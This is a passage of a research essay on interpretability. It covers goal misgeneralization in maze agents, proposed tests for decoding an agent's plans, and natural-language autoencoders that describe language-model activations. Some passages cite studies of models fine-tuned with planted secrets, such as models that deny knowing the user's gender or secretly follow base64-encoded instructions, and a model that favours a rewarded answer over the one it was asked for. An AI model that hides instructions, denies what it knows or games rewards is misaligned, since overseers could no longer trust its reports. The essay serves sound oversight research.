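Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that track where the cheese is. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both. Raising a single activation could draw the mouse to the corresponding spot in the maze. But in one example, the mouse ignored activations for cheese far from the corner. A decoder that read only these channels might report that the mouse was going for the cheese when it was heading for the corner.

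More recent work explains how a wrong goal can survive training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", that calls for the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels. Let *α* be the share of levels in which the two come apart, and suppose that every level pays between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

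$$V(\text{best policy}) - V(\text{proxy policy}) \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha.$$

If training stops within 2% of the best possible score, and the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior in only 2% of levels, training may therefore leave the proxy in place. The CoinRun agents did better than this worst case, as including 2% of such levels helped them considerably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training with an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese would then keep getting mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. They prove that ideal training of this kind prevents the failure. Current methods reduce it but don't always prevent it, and they need a reward that is reliable in the unusual levels too.

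What the agent learned earlier also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, most of them on one object and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for 276 pairs. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted, for about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, which object an agent would choose more often. Agents kept some of their attraction to features of the first object after training on the second, so a label based only on the latest stage of training can be wrong.

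Shape usually mattered more to these agents than colour, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained on yellow lines, preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. A designer who has trained an agent to fetch a red key therefore can't assume that it is looking for a key, or for something red, without testing it on objects that have only one of those features.

### Can people identify a known goal?

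If an agent's behaviour matches its reward, the reward can serve as the correct answer when testing explanations. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people game positions, each with an explanation of an agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Every position appeared with explanations from all four agents, so participants could not identify the goal from the position alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

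| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Map of what on the screen most affected that action | 22.5% | 24.4% |

Participants did best with the video, which showed what the agent did in a similar situation, so they were mostly inferring its goal from its behaviour. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign without knowing what it would do next.

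Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped them. The next-action explanation barely helped, yet they rated their understanding of it at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the video's 3.56. A plan decoder that people find clear and convincing could be just as unhelpful, so its answers also need to be checked against known correct ones. This study took the correct answers from the reward, which is reasonable because the agents played the game they had trained on. But the reward identifies only a goal for the whole game.

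### A cue and a diversion in the two-key maze

To test for a plan, we need a choice that the agent has yet to make and an outcome that sometimes differs from it. The two-key maze can provide both if we change it slightly. Nobody seems to have published this exact test, but a small recurrent network should be enough to run it:

1. At the start, a sign shows A or B, chosen by a coin toss, and then disappears. Only the key on the sign opens the door. The agent needs a memory, because it can't see the sign from the corridor.
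2. The keys swap branches at random, so neither letter goes with a direction.
3. A tile at the fork has a mark on it in half of the episodes. During training the mark means nothing. Once the agent reliably fetches the right key, we freeze it.
4. We then switch the tile on. In marked episodes, it carries the agent into the branch it didn't choose, and a gate shuts behind it.
5. We save the agent's activations at the third step, before it reaches the tile, and ask the decoder which key the agent is planning to fetch.

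The decoder receives these activations together with a written description of the maze that includes the mark. A board-only baseline receives only the description, which omits what the sign showed, so it can't score above 50%.

The decoder also has to learn what the tile does, because otherwise even a decoder that predicts outcomes would name the key on the sign. We can therefore train it on the question "Which key will the agent end up with?" in both kinds of episode. We ask "Which key is it planning to fetch?" only in unmarked episodes, where the two questions have the same answer. Like the CoinRun agent's training, the decoder's training then fits two different rules, and we can find out which one it learned by asking the second question in marked episodes.

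| Who answers the plan question | Unmarked: names the key on the sign | Marked: names the key on the sign | Marked: names the key the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-only baseline | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal plan reporter | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ideal outcome predictor | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the sign shows A and key A is on the left. At the third step the agent is heading for key A, but the tile sends it right, it picks up key B, and the door stays locked. A hindsight label would be "key B", while the correct plan label is "key A". With 400 marked episodes, luck would rarely move a score of 50% by more than five points, so the two ideal decoders would be easy to tell apart. A real decoder might score near 100% in unmarked episodes and near 50% in marked ones, which would suggest it hadn't learned to separate the two questions.

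The plan labels are only as accurate as the agent is reliable in following the sign. The most direct check is to run the same unmarked maze twice with different signs and see whether the agent fetches different keys. An agent can succeed without following the intended goal, as the coin-collecting agent in CoinRun did. Here, an agent that ignores the sign will still fetch the right key half the time, so its success rate should be compared with 50%. If the agent fetches the right key in 95% of episodes, up to about 5% of the plan labels may be wrong.

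Swapping the keys' positions shows whether the agent is going for a key or a location. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) uses the same swap with machines that watch an agent. The agent repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects trade places. Infants expect the agent to prefer the object over the location, and the benchmark tests whether machines do too. If our agent had trained with key A always on the left, "key A" and "left" would be equally good labels for its subgoal.

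We can also change the maze while the agent is moving. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes to infer what an agent intends by altering its environment and seeing how it adapts, and applies this to CoinRun. The standard agent ignores the coin when someone moves it, while an agent trained with coins in many places follows it. In our maze, we could take key A away while the agent watches from the corridor, and see whether it still turns left. This test assumes the agent understands the change as we do, but an agent that has never seen a key disappear may turn left anyway.

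### A remembered cue or an adopted plan

The test separates plans from outcomes, but a decoder could also pass it by reading the agent's memory of the sign, even if the agent forms no plan before it reaches the fork.

To pull the sign and the plan apart, we can sometimes show a red flag next to the sign, which means that the other key opens the door. Like the sign, it disappears after the first step. We leave flags out of the plan questions in training, but include them in the questions about which key the agent will end up with. If the sign shows A, the decoders should give these answers:

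| Episode | Decoder that reads the sign | Plan reporter | Outcome predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, no marked tile | A | A | A |
| Marked tile | A | A | B |
| Flag | A | B | B |
| Flag and marked tile | A | B | A |

Only the plan reporter is right in every row. But a capable decoder could still read the sign and the flag separately and combine them itself, even if the agent hadn't done so yet. A linear probe is useful here because it can't do that. Let *x* be 0 for sign A and 1 for sign B, and let *f* be 1 if there is a flag and 0 if there isn't. The right key is B when *x* and *f* differ. A linear probe answers B when a weighted sum passes a threshold:

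$$w_1 x + w_2 f > t.$$

The probe gets both cases with key B right only if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*, and it gets sign A without a flag right only if *t* isn't negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, so the probe wrongly outputs B for sign B with a flag. If a linear probe can nevertheless decode the right key from the activations at the third step, the agent has probably already combined the sign and the flag. Networks can combine inputs without using the result, so we would still have to alter the combined representation and see whether the agent turns the other way.

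Some evidence suggests that networks do represent such combinations. The agent in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has to work out from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that are mostly inactive. Some features corresponded to general facts about the task, and others to particular actions under a particular rule. The features match the agent's behaviour, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that they guide it.

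Arghal and colleagues' probes could approximately locate the goal square from a few tokens just before the model began to reason. But when the researchers replaced the activations on such tokens in one layer with activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, the model's actions didn't change. The actions changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either on the tokens that describe the grid or on the one just before the action. These experiments were preliminary, and the model may store the goal in several places, so that no single edit is enough. Still, a decoder could read the goal from activations that have no measurable effect on the model's actions.

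### From planted goals to self-formed ones

A decoder that passed all these tests could report which key an agent had adopted as its subgoal after seeing a sign. People who want a plan decoder are usually more interested in agents that nobody has told what to do. Such an agent may store its goals in a different form, and it may have goals that the decoder's training data had no words for.

Activation Oracles provide indirect evidence that a decoder can go beyond its training. Karvonen and colleagues never trained them on activations from fine-tuned models, but tested them on such models with planted secrets. Some models had a secret word, and others had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, while denying that they knew the user's gender. Another model secretly followed hidden instructions written in base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance. The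 oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model.

The encoded instruction is a goal given as input, like the sign in the maze. The secret word and the user's gender are closer to what we want, because they came from training and are not in the prompt. For all three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as earlier techniques that use the model's internals. On two of the three, they also matched or beat the best prompt-only method.

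The oracles were less successful with richer information. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then asked the oracles for details such as a person's favourite food, giving them activations from a prompt that contained only the name. The open models' oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training, and Claude Haiku 3.5's was right 35% of the time. In another test, models had learned to give risky financial, medical or sporting advice. The oracles helped an auditing program to identify the subject, but generally not to notice that something was wrong with the advice. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find. A plan decoder could similarly report that a plan involved key A, and be correct, but miss what the agent wanted the key for.

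More varied training helped the oracles, which did best with all three kinds of training data in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. When Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced some of the questions with the task of predicting nearby text, most results still improved. This suggests that a plan decoder should train on many kinds of designed goals, such as signs, manager subgoals and ordered rewards, instead of a million examples of signs in one maze.

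The comparison is limited because researchers chose each of these secrets and planted it with narrow fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues point out that ordinary training changes many things at once. Their oracles also often produce wrong guesses and rarely indicate uncertainty. Unlike a chess decoder, the oracles start as close copies of the models they read.

Goal misgeneralization allows a more direct test, because nobody chose the goal that the CoinRun agent learned. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one maze agent to pursue different objects, much as Brown and Young did, so that the copies' activations stay in a similar format. They would train the decoder on copies that pursue the intended object and test it on copies that have learned to pursue something else. Moving the objects around would show what each copy actually pursues, and researchers could check the decoder's answers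 against that. A decoder that had only learned to name the rewarded object would fail on the test copies, just as it would if it answered "the coin" for an agent that runs straight past the coin. The test would work only for unintended goals simple enough to discover by moving objects, and it would check the agent's goal but not its route.

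## Training a decoder without plan labels

Every decoder discussed so far learned from answers that a person, a program or an experiment supplied. When an agent has formed its own goal, nobody has those answers. One alternative is to train a decoder to describe an activation instead of answering questions about it. The description must be good enough for a second model to rebuild the activation from it. The training target is then the activation itself, which is always available.

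In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a system for Anthropic's Claude models. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it; here, the compressed form is English text.

### From activation to text and back

Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model processes a text. The researchers save its activation on one token in a middle or late layer and rescale it to length one.
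2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which this activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description a few short paragraphs long.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, without the original text, and outputs a vector.
4. The two models are adjusted to bring that vector closer to the original activation.

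The quantity they reduce is the squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is a description of it written by the verbalizer *AV*, and *AR(z)* is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with *h* as the target. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, giving it a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. Researchers measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The Claude autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

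The method still needs some labels, because a fresh copy of the target has never received an activation in place of a word and its descriptions are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a supervised "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions already explain 30% to 40% of the variance. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to this starting point. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

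Opus 4.5 is given only the text, so its lists are guesses about what another model might be computing, and later training may not correct them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started one autoencoder normally and another on implausible claims. The two ended up explaining almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second one's. Nobody has checked how reliable that judge was, but the gap is large.

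### Why this is attractive for plans

If a plan takes up part of the activation, a description that includes the plan should allow a better reconstruction. Training should then reward the verbalizer for describing the plan, even if the researchers don't know what it is or ask about it. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. It would have been hard to think of the right question in advance, but the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

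Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a plan. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the second line did end with "rabbit". They then edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, this changed the rhyme, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

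This is good evidence that the description picked up something that guides the model's writing, although the added vector might only promote the word "mouse". A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the model may respond to the vector as it would to a new instruction in its prompt. The result would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a stored instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs.

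### A plan that takes up 2% of the activation

How strongly the reward favours a correct plan depends on how much of the activation's variance the plan accounts for. Suppose that in a game-playing agent, the board accounts for 90% of the variance, the plan for 2%, and things no description captures for the other 8%, and that the three vary independently.

| Description | Variance explained |
|---|---|
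| The whole board, no plan | 90% |
| The whole board and the right plan | 92% |
| The whole board and a wrong plan, which the reconstructor takes at face value | 88% |
| The whole board and a plan that is right half the time, which the reconstructor discounts | 90.5% |
| 97% of the board information and the right plan | 89.3% |

A wrong plan costs more than no plan because the reconstructor removes none of the plan's variance and adds an equal amount of its own. But a reconstructor that often receives wrong plans learns to give them less weight. If the verbalizer names the right plan with probability *r* and otherwise names an unrelated one, the best reconstructor scales the named plan's vector by *r*, and mentioning plans then raises the variance explained by

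$$0.02\,r^2.$$

This is 0.5 percentage points at *r* = 0.5 and 0.02 points at *r* = 0.1. With this reconstructor, the reward for a right plan exceeds the reward for a wrong one by 0.04*r* on average, so a verbalizer that starts out guessing gets very little reward for improving its guesses. Describing the board slightly better would raise its reward more. In the last row of the table, omitting 3% of the board information lowers the reward by more than the correct plan raises it.

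The real incentive to name the plan could be even weaker. If three quarters of the plan's variance is predictable from the board, the reconstructor can recover that much from a description of the pieces, and naming the plan adds at most half a point.

A small advantage can add up over many training steps, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the variance explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further percentage point takes longer than the last. The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for Leela. The coming rhyme may take up much more of the activation at the end of a line of verse, which would explain why the word "rabbit" was easy to find.

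Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out a problem that doesn't depend on size in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose four equally likely activations point left, right, up and down, where left and right stand for plans to fetch key A and key B, and up and down stand for two other plans. The description "it plans to fetch a key" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't help the reconstructor make a better guess and gets no reward.

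### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that explains what it does. In their example, the description lists words the state is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the explanation could be deleted, or replaced with a false one whose wording leads to a similar vector, without affecting the reconstruction score.

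A chess description might contain "queen and bishop aimed at h7" and "planning to give mate there". The second phrase can improve the reconstruction if the plan has its own direction in the activation, and Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can matter. Their argument is stronger for the purpose of a move than for the move itself, because "queen to h5 next" may identify a particular vector, while "in order to tie down the black rook" may add nothing the reconstructor can use.

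Denamganaï used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to measure the difference between identifying and explaining. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of several competing descriptions, and the description whose reconstruction was closest in direction to the real activation won. The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Against copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it won 60.2% of comparisons, and the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes the rate expected by chance.

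On average, making one claim false moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the real activation, while using a description of a different conversation moved it 23.86 degrees further. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees further, so rewording true claims increased the error more than making one claim false did.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact 60.2%, which comes from 35 conversations and one autoencoder in a draft paper. Denamganaï also assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful. If a claim was already false before it was changed, the comparison was between two false claims, and the expected score is near 50%. The experiment also tested only claims about the contents of the conversation, not claims about plans.

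### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in their descriptions, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations. Deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four released autoencoders, using a language model to compare each claim with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For one text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave three other names. The descriptions were still useful, since another model could use them to pick the true continuation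 of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The 76% to 93% range doesn't directly measure errors about plans, because a correctly described plan that the text never mentions could also count as unsupported.

The two models might also develop a private code, in which false wording helps the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, and that two natural changes to the training didn't prevent it. Real autoencoders show less sign of it. Paraphrasing the Claude descriptions or translating them into French did little harm, and in Denamganaï's test the loss from a typical rewrite by another model was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description.

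The closest evidence on plans comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems without writing out any reasoning, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. The score rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details useful to an auditor may give way to details more useful for reconstruction, as the 2% example would predict, but they haven't established this as the cause.

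Their other results are more encouraging. Qwen named an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, with almost every wording of the question. The descriptions therefore made explicit something Qwen couldn't readily report from the text.

### Proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "left" or "up", the description "it plans to fetch a key" rules out "up" and now earns a reward. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, with similar usefulness. Most claims still failed the check, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't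 guarantee true claims.

Bazzani and Mossing give the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. In the last 50 training rounds, they also use a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that favour a true account over a similar false one. Both methods are practical for claims about a text or a board, but applying them to plans would require someone to know which account of the plan is true, and that label is missing.

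Šekrst and Geld's proposal avoids this by listing identifying and characterising claims separately and treating the characterising claims as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them. A researcher edits one claim, checks whether the reconstruction changes, and steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment. For a chess agent, a researcher could change "mate on h7" to "win the pawn on b7" and see which move the agent plays. This tests a plan without a label, but the verbalizer must first describe the plan.

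### An agent with no language of its own

All of the autoencoders described here read language models, not game-playing agents. Their design takes advantage of this by starting both the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the target. The match doesn't have to be exact, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target with little loss. But Leela can't write a description, so the verbalizer would have to be a separate language model with a bridge like QUEEN's or LLAMIA's. The reconstructor would need a bridge in the other direction, from text to Leela's activations.

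The warm start would also need new material, because there is no text to summarise. A program could write accurate descriptions of the board, but the verbalizer would then have no practice at describing plans, and the penalty on changes in wording would discourage it from starting to describe them. Human commentary does mention plans, but these are the commentator's guesses, and Zhang and Turner's result suggests that reconstruction might leave many of the wrong guesses uncorrected.

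Text inversion would be a worse problem for Leela than it is for language models. The Claude descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens and the original texts are often longer, so the verbalizer can't copy everything. But a chess position fits in one line of FEN. If the reconstructor contained Leela's own early layers, as in the original design, it could process that line and reproduce the activation exactly. The verbalizer would then get a perfect reward for a description that doesn't mention a plan.

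One possible solution is to give the reconstructor the board as an input and reward the description only for the information it adds. In the earlier example, the plan would then account for 2 of the remaining 10 points, or 20%, instead of 2%. With a chess network that has no memory, this works only if the reconstructor is too weak to compute the rest of the activations from the board. The method is better suited to an agent with a memory, because its activations also depend on what it saw earlier. The two-key maze with the disappearing sign would be a good first test. Researchers could train the autoencoder without giving it the sign as an input, then count how often its descriptions name the right key.
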